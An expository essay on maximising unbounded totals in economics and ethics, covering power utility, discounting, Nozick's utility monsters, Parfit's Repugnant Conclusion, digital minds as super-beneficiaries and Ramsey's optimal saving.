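# Maximising a total without limit: endless horizons, growth rates, infinite sums and utility monsters

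## What does it mean to maximise a total without limit?

Many goals involve making a total as large as possible. A utilitarian wants the largest sum of welfare, an investor wants the most wealth, and the planner in a growth model wants the greatest total well-being over all future years. For some of these goals, a larger total is always better, however large it already is. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers have asked what an agent with such a goal would do if it pursued the goal without error, and some of their answers are strange. The agent may put off enjoyment for ever, or be unable to choose between two options that are both infinitely good.

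### Utility and totals

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to an objective, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It can stand for happiness, strength of preference, or a physical quantity such as tonnes of steel. When an agent doesn't know which outcome an act will lead to, the usual rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

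Choosing between uncertain outcomes takes more than ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Weighted by probability, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The better choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between the values as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each changes no decision of this kind.

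An aggregate objective sums utility over times, individuals or units, and ranks a larger sum above a smaller one. Adding is straightforward when the units are interchangeable and easy to count, as when several builders share a stock of timber and the aim is to build the most houses. Adding welfare is harder, because if utility only represents each person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare Alice's 10 with Bob's 10. Maximising total welfare therefore requires the large assumption that such comparisons make sense.

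### Wanting more and having no ceiling

Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that it falls as people get richer. For example, a lottery ticket might offer an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper can't, although the odds and prizes are the same for both.

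Falling marginal utility is compatible with three long-run patterns, which are often confused. The first is satiation, where beyond some point more of the good adds nothing. For example, someone might want a hundred books and be indifferent to one more. In the second, utility rises forever but stays below a ceiling. If utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, it is 0.9 at c = 10 and 0.99 at c = 100. Every extra unit adds something, but utility never reaches 1. In the third, utility has no ceiling. The logarithm of c grows very slowly and c itself grows fast, but both eventually exceed any given number.

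"Always wants more" and "has no upper limit" are separate properties. An agent with utility 1 − 1/c always wants more, yet its utility stays below 1. The economist Frank Ramsey made the same distinction in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the paper that founded the theory of optimal saving. He reasoned that as capital grows without end, enjoyment must either stop rising, approach a finite limit, or rise to infinity. He dismissed the infinite case because he thought economic causes could only ever yield a finite rate of enjoyment. He called the highest rate Bliss, whether a community reaches it or only approaches it.

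One family of formulas covers both the bounded and the unbounded cases. Power utility is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with log c (the natural logarithm) at η = 1.

The number η (eta) sets how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption, c, rises. Each extra unit is worth c^(−η). At η = 0, marginal utility doesn't fall. At η = 2, a person with ten times the consumption gets a hundredth of the benefit from one more unit. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) lists this family of utility functions as one of the two most commonly used in theory and practice.

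| Consumption c | η = 0 (utility is c) | η = 1 (utility is log c) | η = 2 (utility is −1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.001 |

In the η = 1 column, every tenfold rise in c adds 2.30. In the η = 2 column, the step from 1 to 10 gives nine tenths of all the improvement possible above c = 1. (Adding 1 to each entry in that column gives 1 − 1/c.) Power utility has a ceiling only when η is greater than 1.

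Someone with c = 10 can keep it, or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of dropping to 1 and a 10% chance of a prize. At η = 0, the gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 91. At η = 1, the prize must exceed ten billion, an absurdly large but finite amount. At η = 2, no prize is large enough. Even unlimited consumption would raise utility only from 0.9 to 1 on the shifted scale, so this person turns down every gamble with at least a 10% chance of dropping to 1.

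In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) applied similar curves to a larger gamble. He imagined a technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and asked how long a society should run it. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years' consumption. In the model, the society should continue until that figure reaches ten, the ratio of 10% growth to 1% risk. With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, the figure reaches ten after four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says the risk figures are made up, and the results depend heavily on them. At a risk of 2% a year, the society should stop at once even with log utility, which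 has no upper limit.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, two economists who study the same trade-off, treat values of η from 0.7 to 2 as reasonable, a range that spans both sides of 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a value above 1, in line with most of the evidence. But that evidence comes from choices over ordinary incomes. The formula's ceiling depends on what happens to utility as consumption goes to infinity, which nobody has observed, and it's a stretch to infer that from ordinary choices.

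### Four ways for a total to grow

A ceiling on each individual's utility does not put a ceiling on the total. Jones has a formula that makes this easy to see. If N people each enjoy utility u(c) a year for ever, and later utility loses weight at a rate δ a year, the total is

N × u(c) ÷ δ.

If a thousand people each have u(c) = 1 − 1/c with c = 10, and the discount rate is 2%, the total is 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.02, or 45,000. Making them infinitely rich would raise it only to 50,000. Either doubling their number or halving the discount rate would raise it to 90,000.

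A total can therefore grow without limit through more utility per individual, if utility is unbounded above, or through more individuals or more time. Adding individuals or time avoids falling marginal utility, since the thousandth person or year adds as much as the first. This is why Jones's cautious result for η = 2 has an exception. If the dangerous technology also cuts ordinary mortality, the extra years of life can make large risks of extinction acceptable again.

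When the number of people can vary, the zero point of the utility scale is no longer arbitrary. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, every life has negative utility and each new person lowers the total. If it is 1 − 1/c, a new person raises the total whenever their consumption is above 1. The same problem arises in Jones, where death has a utility of zero. With η above 1, everyone would be better off dead unless the formula includes a positive constant, which has to be chosen carefully.

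The fourth way is through larger possible prizes in a gamble. Consider a half chance of 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is greater than any finite number. Yet any prize the gambler wins is finite. The prizes must still consist of something, such as riches or long lives, but here it is enough that their possible size has no upper limit.

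### Endless sums and discounting

The standard way to add up infinitely many terms is to track the running total, the sum of the terms so far. For 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, the running total goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and approaches 1, so the sum converges to 1. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, it goes 1, 2, 3 and doesn't approach any fixed number, so the sum diverges.

An infinite sum can diverge even when its terms shrink to zero. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, but it grows without limit. Ramsey used this fact in a footnote to show that a community that saves £1 in the first year, 50p in the second, a third of a pound in the third and so on will eventually accumulate any amount of capital, even though its yearly sacrifice shrinks to zero.

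Divergence is a practical problem for a maximiser as well as a mathematical one, because it can make it impossible to rank plans by their totals. A stream of 2 units of utility a year for ever is better in every year than a stream of 1 unit a year for ever. But both sums are infinite, and ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so the standard total counts them as equal, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). The problem is worse if every available plan has a sum that fails to converge, because the instruction to choose the plan with the largest total then has no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) finds this difficulty in the most natural statement of Ramsey's own problem.

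The usual way to keep the total finite is to discount, multiplying utility at time t by e^(−δt), a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks over time. With δ at 2% a year, one unit of utility a year for ever has a total of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, and the first century supplies about 43 of those units. Small changes in the rate have large effects over long spans. Ramsey considered a rate of about three quarters of one per cent, at which the weight on utility halves every century. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), who was attacking the practice, calculated that at 5% effects on welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. Whether anyone should discount utility is a separate dispute.

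"Discounting" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares discounting in biology, economics and machine learning and traces it to three origins: impatience, the risk of not being there to collect, and a changing reference point, such as a growing population. Here δ means only the weight that utility loses because it comes later. A planner who allows for the chance of extinction is instead calculating an expected value, although the algebra looks the same. A planner can also care less about an extra pound for rich descendants without a positive δ, because marginal utility falls as people get richer.

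Discounting doesn't always produce a finite total, either. If consumption grows at 3% a year, utility equals consumption and the discount rate is 2%, each year's discounted utility is larger than the last and the sum diverges. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a matching rule for a reward that can be collected only once, under which the agent waits as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. If it always does, the agent never collects the reward.

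Growiec and Prettner show how this affects a planner choosing between normal growth of 1.75% a year and AI-driven growth of 30%, with some chance that the AI wipes out humanity at the start. At a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28% if η = 1.5 and 45% if η = 1. If η = 0.7, the total with AI is infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If the discount rate is then lowered to 0.2%, the total without AI is infinite too, and the model can't give a maximum acceptable risk.

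### Why study a perfect maximiser

No real person or government behaves like this planner, and no real community is like Ramsey's, which lives for ever, never changes in size, never changes its mind and never suffers a war or an earthquake. It is fair to ask what anyone can learn from such a model.

The idealisation isolates the goal. When a real government saves too little, the cause might be short terms of office, bad forecasts or selfishness. Without those causes, any odd behaviour that remains must come from the objective or from the available opportunities. The economist Tjalling Koopmans turned this into a method. Since nobody can know in advance what difficulties an attractive principle will meet, he proposed working out its consequences in worlds that are not too implausible and then asking whether it still looks attractive. A bad result counts against the objective as a guide to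 action. It doesn't predict what people will do, and people's failure to behave like maximisers doesn't settle whether they should.

How would such a maximiser divide resources between individuals? Would it ever stop investing, and would it always choose faster growth over a higher starting level? How could it compare options whose totals are infinite, or gambles whose prizes have no upper limit? If the answers are unacceptable, can discounting, a cap or a "good enough" rule fix the goal without creating other problems?

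## Who gets the resources when only the total counts?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more utility from whatever other people give up than those people lose. Anyone who wants the largest total of utility should then give the monsters everything. Nozick thought this embarrassed utilitarians, because their theory seemed to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He spent only two sentences on the idea and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, never responded to the book's many critics. Other philosophers have therefore had to work out what such a being would be like and whether it would get everything.

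### Dividing a fixed stock

Suppose a planner has a fixed stock of food and wants the largest possible sum of utility. If one more loaf would do more for Alice than for Bob, moving a loaf from Bob to Alice raises the sum. The planner can keep making such transfers until the last bit of food does as much for each person who has any. At the best division, then, everyone who gets something has the same marginal utility. (The rule also applies across time, where later generations can become the favoured claimants because saved resources grow.)

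Let each person's utility be w × u(x), where x is their food and w is their efficiency at turning food into utility. With power utility, marginal utility is w × x^(−η). Maximising the total makes this equal for everyone, so each person's food is proportional to w^(1/η).

In one example, 1,000 ordinary people, each with a weight of 1, and one monster with a weight of 100 have 1,001 loaves to divide. An equal split would give everyone one loaf.

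| How utility depends on food | Monster's food compared with an ordinary person's | Monster's share of the stock | Loaves left for each ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 (−1/x) | 10 times | 1% | 0.99 |
| η = 1 (log x) | 100 times | 9% | 0.91 |
| η = 0.5 (√x) | 10,000 times | 91% | 0.09 |
| η = 0 (x) | everything | 100% | 0 |

The monster is equally efficient in every row, but its share is 100/1,100 with log utility and 10,000/11,000 with square roots. An ordinary person loses only 9% of an equal share with log utility, but 91% with square roots, where the sum of utility triples from 1,100 to about 3,300. So an efficient monster ruins the ordinary people only if its marginal utility also falls slowly, or not at all, as it gets more resources.

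To leave everyone else with a tenth of a loaf, the monster needs a weight of about 95 with square-root utility, about 9,000 with log utility, and about 81 million at η = 2. Every individual's utility has a ceiling at η = 2, but a large enough weight still leaves the others close to starvation, so a ceiling doesn't guarantee their safety.

Most of these creatures don't fit Nozick's description of a utility monster. His monster gains more from any sacrifice than others lose, however much it already has, so its marginal utility must never drop below anyone else's. The creature with logarithmic utility stops qualifying once it has more than a hundred times what an ordinary person has, because the next loaf would then do an ordinary person more good.

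### Does the monster need an unimaginably good life?

Derek Parfit doubted that a utility monster was possible, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called it "a deep impossibility". If billions of people were on starvation rations, a small fraction of the monster's food would do them an enormous amount of good. Giving that food to the monster would do more good only if the monster's life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit concluded that the monster is not a good objection to utilitarianism, because nobody can test a moral principle on a case they can't imagine.

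That seems too hasty. The philosopher Luca Stroppa points out in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that people may be just as bad at imagining enormous populations, which Parfit used as test cases. And someone who can't imagine the monster's life can still understand the claim that no amount of goodness for one being would be enough.

The economist Gregory Ponthiere argued in 2024 that Parfit was also looking at the wrong quantity. The division of the food depends on marginal utility, which doesn't change when a constant is added to or subtracted from a being's utility. If the monster's utility in the square-root case is lowered by 10,000, it becomes the most miserable creature in the world, at about −7,000, but it still gets 91% of the food. Ponthiere therefore calls a being an "S-utility monster" if the sum-maximising division leaves each ordinary person with at most a fraction S of an equal share.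 The square-root monster qualifies at S = 0.1. The log creature qualifies only once S reaches 0.91, which is so close to an equal share that the word "monster" hardly fits.

This answers Parfit's doubt about the quality of the monster's life, but he could restate the doubt in terms of gains. In the square-root case, compared with an equal split, the monster gains about 2,900 units and each ordinary person loses 0.7 units by losing nine tenths of their food. A gain 4,000 times as large as that loss is nearly as hard to imagine as a life 4,000 times as good.

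Ponthiere's own candidates are less exotic: people who live a long time. Someone who lives K times as long as normal, and spreads x units of food evenly over that life, has a lifetime well-being of K × u(x/K). Equalising marginal utility gives this person K times as much food as a short-lived one, whatever the exact shape of u, as long as marginal utility falls. One person with a tenfold lifespan among 1,000 others gets only about 1% of the stock. A large group can take more. If there are O long-lived people and N others, the long-lived form a collective S-utility monster when K is at least

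1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/O.

Ponthiere applied this to Australia, where the longer-lived half of the population lives roughly 40% longer than the other half. The shorter-lived half would get about 83% of an equal share. Their share would fall to a tenth of an equal share only if the longer-lived half lived 19 times as long as they did.

The result assumes that well-being adds up over years and that nobody's lifespan depends on how the food is divided. It is also much less monstrous than the label suggests, because everyone gets the same amount of food per year, and the long-lived get more in total only because they eat for more years. Ponthiere accepts that leaving people 83% of an equal share need not be unacceptable. He adds that Nozick would still object, because Nozick was against taking resources from people on the grounds that somebody else would gain more from them, whatever the amount.

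### A monster in pain

A huge gain is easier to imagine if the monster starts out in a terrible state. In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes a being that can't be killed and suffers immensely at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. If a large amount of unowned resources turned up, Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get all of it. If he's right, it isn't inherently absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined.

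Chappell starts the monster in misery because he thinks there may well be a cap on how well a life can go, but no cap on how badly. He supports the cap on happiness by arguing that it would be foolish to swap a certain fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred good years or instant death, so a hundred years must be worth less than twice as much as fifty. But this shows only that extra good years have falling marginal value. Someone with log or square-root utility would also refuse the gamble, and neither function has a cap. The claim about suffering is easier to accept, and it matters more to the argument. If each extra year of relief is worth as much as the last, the monster's marginal utility never falls, and it behaves like the monster with linear utility.

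It also matters that nobody owns the pile. In Nozick's story the resources are taken from people, which is much of what he objected to. Chappell leaves this out on purpose, to isolate the question of one against many, and then considers a case that includes it. In that case, people must give up what they already have, and even die, to relieve the monster, and there are no future generations to worry about. He grants that the utilitarian answer is much less obvious here, but still defends it. Critics may be favouring the people who happened to start out with the resources.

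Chappell suggests two possible reasons why the original monster seems so much worse. Readers may fail to imagine what Nozick asked for and instead picture a creature with some modest limit on its happiness. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would lower the total. Or readers may care less about helping someone who is already doing well.

A referee gave Chappell a case that tests whether numbers matter even among the badly off. The monster is at −220 and nine other individuals are each at −200. There are ten resources, each worth two points to the monster or one point to anyone else. Giving all ten to the monster produces the largest available total and leaves everyone equal at −200. Some people would still prefer to give one to each individual. Chappell thinks it is unfair to treat individuals identically when their needs differ, but admits that he could be wrong about the case.

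### What other principles would give the monster

Prioritarianism is the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A prioritarian planner applies a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to each individual's utility and adds up the results. An egalitarian planner can equalise either the food or the utility. These principles lead to very different ways of dividing the food between the 1,000 ordinary people and the monster with a weight of 100.

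| Principle | Monster's share if utility is √x | Monster's share if utility is x |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utility | 91% | 100% |
| Largest sum of square roots of utility (prioritarian) | 2% | 9% |
| Equal food | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal utility | 0.00001% | 0.001% |
| Property rights | depends on who owns the food | depends on who owns the food |

Prioritarianism does well here only because a weight of 100 isn't very large. With linear utility, a monster with a weight of about 9,000 would again leave everyone else with a tenth of a loaf. Prioritarians also have to care about levels of utility, which a utilitarian can ignore when dividing food. Chappell credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with the resulting worry that a "Priority Monster" might be so badly off that the slightest relief to it would justify terrible harm to everybody else.

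Equal food is simple, but it ignores need. A person with an expensive disability gets the same amount as someone who can live well on very little. Equal utility gives the most food to whoever is worst at turning it into utility, so the efficient monster gets almost nothing. If the monster is replaced by one person with a weight of 1/100, that person gets 91% of the stock under square-root utility, the same share the efficient monster got under utilitarianism.

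Nozick would first ask who owns the loaves. *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Reason magazine's review of his book, quotes his view that people have separate lives, "and so no one may be sacrificed for others". A utilitarian rejects this inviolability, as Essential Scholars (2022) explains, because sacrificing one person can easily benefit several. If each of the 1,001 individuals owns a loaf, the monster keeps its own and can ask the others for gifts. Such rights prevent forced transfers but still allow very unequal outcomes, since a monster that came by all 1,001 loaves honestly can keep them while everyone else goes hungry.

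### Many small lives instead of one enormous one

Parfit thought that a large enough number of people could outweigh others in a way that the quality of a single life could not. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. More than a hundred trillion people with lives worth 0.01 each, barely better than nothing, have a higher total. Parfit imagined these people with nothing but "muzak and potatoes", and compared them to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each. He called this population another utility monster, one that people can imagine. The claim that some such population would be better than ten billion excellent lives is the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being has to accept it.

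Whether a maximiser with a fixed stock would create this crowd depends on how much each person needs for life to be worth living. Suppose utility is again 1 − 1/c, so that a life with less than one unit is worse than nothing. If there are 1,000 units to share, 100 people with 10 units each have a total utility of 90. The maximum is 250, from 500 people with 2 units each. With 990 people, each life is barely worth living and the total falls to about 10. As Parfit pointed out in a footnote, it takes a lot of resources just to make each life worth living. If utility is √c instead, any amount above zero is enough. With n people the total is √(1,000 × n), which rises without limit as the portions shrink. Falling marginal utility, which worked against a single monster, here favours sharing the stock among more people.

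Parfit reasoned that if a principle ranks a terrible outcome first, our inability to bring that outcome about is no defence of the principle.

Giving up on totals isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, as another of Parfit's arguments shows. In a version with made-up numbers, the first world has ten billion people with a welfare of 100. A second world adds ten billion more at 50, on a continent that the first group hasn't discovered. The extra lives are well worth living and harm nobody, so it's hard to believe that adding them makes things worse. In a third world, everyone is at 80. The worse-off half gains 30 each, the better-off half loses 20 each, and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. It seems to follow that twenty billion people at 80 are no worse than ten billion at 100, yet most people believe that they are worse. Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox.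 Repeating the steps leads towards ever larger populations with little more than muzak and potatoes.

Philosophers have tried for decades to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight kinds of response, the last of which is to accept the conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) defended a strong form of lexical superiority, roughly the view that enough of some higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. But *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* explains that several theorems prove that any theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, or something even worse, unless it violates conditions that seem very convincing.

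Stroppa's "Monstrous Conclusion" runs in the opposite direction: for any population, there is a better one with a single member. Both the total view and the average view imply this if welfare has no upper limit, because one being's welfare could then exceed any population's total or average. Nobody in this comparison has to suffer a loss, and a population of one contains no inequality, so harm and unfairness can't fully explain why the monster seems wrong. Stroppa prefers to cap how much one individual's welfare can add to the value of a population.

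### Digital minds as claimants

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people may one day build these claimants. They find "monster" potentially offensive, so they call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary". They list nine routes to such a being, all of which assume that software can have interests that matter morally. Software is easy to copy and may be cheap to run. A digital mind could think thousands of times faster than people, spend more of its time happy, and enjoy pleasures beyond the human range. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could give a mind unusually strong desires, or trivially easy ones, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Digital minds might also surpass humans at friendship or achievement. The human brain is also unlikely to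 be exactly the most efficient size for a mind.

Copying and low upkeep are the most troubling routes for a planner because they avoid falling marginal utility. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case where the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, so the planner again faces linear utility, with a weight above 100 for the digital minds.

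*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, objects that this list confuses having most of the world's well-being with being better at turning resources into well-being. A huge population of digital minds could have most of it even if they were no more efficient than humans. This is a fair criticism of the copying route, but not of low upkeep, because minds that each need fewer resources would produce more well-being from the same total.

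The most developed objection concerns the speed of minds. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours seems to live through a thousand days in one, and Shulman and Bostrom count its well-being in this subjective time. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that nobody has explained subjective time in a way that makes it matter. On one theory, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as people report after car crashes. But a pain isn't worse merely because more thoughts are running alongside it. Another theory appeals to the speed of perception. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, and a small bird, the pied flycatcher, at 146. Mogensen doubts that this matters for welfare either, though he admits he can't rule out a better theory. His discussion is mostly about pain, so it may not apply to a fast mind that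 gets more done in a day.

Giving a mind more weight for its stronger pleasures or desires raises the old problem of comparing Alice's 10 with Bob's 10. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made pains more intense than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers could correct this imbalance. The forum post suggests that every mind capable of pleasure might have the same maximum intensity. If so, stronger pleasure could not give a mind a weight of 100. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the strength of desires is hard to compare between minds.

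Experts seem to think Parfit's crowd is more likely than Nozick's monster. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, a group that probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. They asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind arrives by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. But the median forecast was also that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for only 7.5% of all digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. Some participants doubted that "1,000 times" means anything here. Rethink Priorities (2026) also expects that plentiful computing power could bring large numbers of digital minds, each contributing a little to some larger project.

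Large numbers of digital minds could alone cause problems, even for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income because automation has eliminated their jobs. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves freely, Shulman and Bostrom argue, an equal payment will shrink until a human can't live on it. Sharing the money according to benefit is no better for humans, because the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. And if every copy has a vote, the copies will control the tax system.

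The forum post replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many states give disabled people extra money, and few people think this wrongs anyone else, so humans could get more because they cost more to keep alive. That seems right, but if the copies can multiply without limit, any fixed payment per head will eventually use up the money, so something has to restrict the copying. Shulman and Bostrom think such restrictions could be fair, on the grounds that societies would also restrict human reproduction if people could have a baby every few minutes.

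They also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose about a ten-thousandth of the possible value. Humans, they say, might still get more than 90% of what they would have got from owning everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so rich. The forum post complains that they don't explain where this figure comes from, and it depends heavily on how fast marginal utility falls. Suppose that owning everything would give each human a million times the consumption at which life is worth nothing. The compromise leaves them with 100 times that level. If utility is 1 − 1/c, they keep 99% of the utility they would have had from owning everything. If it is log c, they keep a third, and to keep 90%, owning everything would have to give each of them 10^40 times that level. Bostrom had suggested in an earlier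 paper that rich humans might find new and very expensive ways to live well, in which case they would lose much more by getting only 0.01%.

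## Does a maximiser that is never satisfied ever stop investing?

When a planner divides a stock between years instead of people, whatever is saved for a later year grows in the meantime. This gives the planner some of the same reason to favour later years as to favour a utility monster. If there is no last year, there is always a later one in which the stock would do more good, so a planner who wants the largest total could go on saving for ever.

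### A hundred units of capital

Suppose a planner starts with 100 units of capital, which earn 5% a year, compounded continuously. The planner can reinvest the earnings, consume them, or consume some of the capital as well. Later utility counts as much as earlier utility, and for now only the next T years matter.

Two conditions determine the best plan. First, the planner must not be able to gain by moving consumption between years. A unit left invested grows by 5% a year, so marginal utility must fall by 5% a year to cancel the benefit of waiting. Since marginal utility is c^(−η), consumption must grow at 5%/η a year. Second, the plan must use up the capital by year T, since anything left over would be wasted.

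With log utility (η = 1), consumption grows at 5%, as fast as invested capital, so providing for year 40 takes as much of today's capital as providing for year 1. The planner therefore splits the starting capital, K0 = 100, equally between the T years. Consumption starts at K0/T, which is 2 a year if T is 50 and 0.1 a year if T is 1,000.

At η = 2, consumption grows at only 2.5%, and each later year takes 2.5% less of today's capital than the year before it. If consumption starts at C0, the whole plan costs

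(C0 ÷ 0.025) × (1 − e^(−0.025T)).

Setting this equal to 100 gives C0 = 2.5 ÷ (1 − e^(−0.025T)), which approaches 2.5, half the initial income of 5, as T grows.

| Horizon in years | Starting consumption, η = 0.5 | Starting consumption, η = 1 (log) | Starting consumption, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−21 | 0.1 | 2.50 |
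| limit as T grows | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |

The log planner stops investing if there is a last year. With T = 50, consumption rises from 2 to about 24 a year. Capital grows until year 30, and then the planner runs it down to nothing. For any horizon over 20 years, capital peaks exactly 20 years before the end, so with a horizon of 1,000 years it peaks in year 980. With no last year, it never peaks. Consumption in any given year shrinks to zero as the horizon lengthens, and the limit is the worst possible plan, in which capital compounds for ever and nobody consumes any of it.

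Taking limits can produce strange results, so we can also compare endless plans directly. Suppose two planners have log utility, and one always saves half of income while the other always saves 90%. The first starts by consuming 2.5, growing at 2.5% a year, and the second starts at 0.5, growing at 4.5%. The second gets more utility each year after about 80 years, and has a higher running total after about 161. A planner who saves 99% overtakes the 90% saver's running total after about 1,023 years. For any share below 100%, a higher share that is still below 100% eventually gives a larger total, but a planner who saves 100% never consumes anything.

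At η = 2 this race has a winner. Utility is 1 − 1/c, so each year falls short of the ceiling by 1/c. For a planner who always saves a share s of income, the shortfalls add up over all time to

4 ÷ (s × (1 − s)).

The sum is 16 if the planner saves half of income, 44 at 90% and 404 at 99%. Saving more than half brings future utility closer to the ceiling, but it was already getting close, so the extra saving gains little later and loses a lot now. Log utility has no ceiling, so there is always as much left to gain as before. This difference is why the ceiling matters, but the planner at η = 2 never stops investing either. Half of income goes into capital every year for ever, and people live on the other half.

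A ceiling on utility only helps if wealth can grow towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the mathematician David Gale with the example of a society that lives on a cake of size K0, which never spoils or grows. As long as marginal utility falls, equal slices are best, so T generations should get K0/T each. With infinitely many generations, equal slices mean that nobody eats. Any plan that feeds someone is unequal, and the planner can improve it by evening out the slices a little, so no plan is best, whether or not utility has a ceiling.

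### Bliss, and the splurge that never comes

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyment was "ethically indefensible", so he needed another way to handle an endless total. In 1928 he added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, as in the calculation above, and minimised that sum. If a finite amount of capital is enough for Bliss, the community saves until it gets there and then stops. Otherwise it saves for ever.

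The resulting rule is that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption should equal Bliss minus the present rate of utility. John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey how to derive it without calculus. Suppose the community saves 2.5 units a year, as in the example with η = 2, and consumes one extra unit. It then reaches every later stage 0.4 years late, because one unit is 0.4 years' worth of saving. This means it spends 0.4 years at its present level that it would otherwise have spent at Bliss. With consumption at 2.5, utility is 0.4 below the ceiling, so the delay reduces total utility by 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The marginal utility of the extra unit is 1/2.5², which is also 0.16. The gain and the loss are equal, so saving half of income is right.

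Ramsey admitted that his rule demands far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. He also found it remarkable that the share of income to save doesn't depend on the interest rate. In the example, the planner at η = 2 should save half of income whether capital earns 5% or 1%. A higher rate makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and less in need of help, and here the two effects cancel.

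By the late 1950s, other economists were maximising undiscounted utility without Ramsey's precaution. Jan Tinbergen had studied an economy with a constant return on capital and concluded that a nation should consume only the bare minimum for subsistence, for ever. The Indian economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty explained how this could happen in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (1960). The undiscounted total is infinite for the plans under comparison, so it can't rank them. Solving the problem for a finite horizon and letting the horizon grow doesn't help, because the best plans then approach permanent subsistence, which gives people the lowest possible utility at every moment. A sequence of best plans can therefore have a terrible plan as its limit, as in the K0/T example.

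Chakravarty wasn't satisfied with Ramsey's method either. It works if some finite level of consumption achieves Bliss. If people can only approach Bliss, whether it works depends on how fast they do so. Suppose utility is 1 − 1/c and consumption starts at 1 and rises by one unit a year. Utility then falls short of its ceiling by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these shortfalls grows without limit, so the method may give no answer even when utility has a ceiling and consumption grows forever.

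He added that switching to a different utility scale with the same ordering of outcomes can change the verdict. If utility is 1 − 1/c², for example, the shortfalls become 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks utility only ranks outcomes, but less serious for a planner who adds utilities across years and so already treats the gaps between them as meaningful. That planner can reply that the two scales represent different values, which may well justify different plans.

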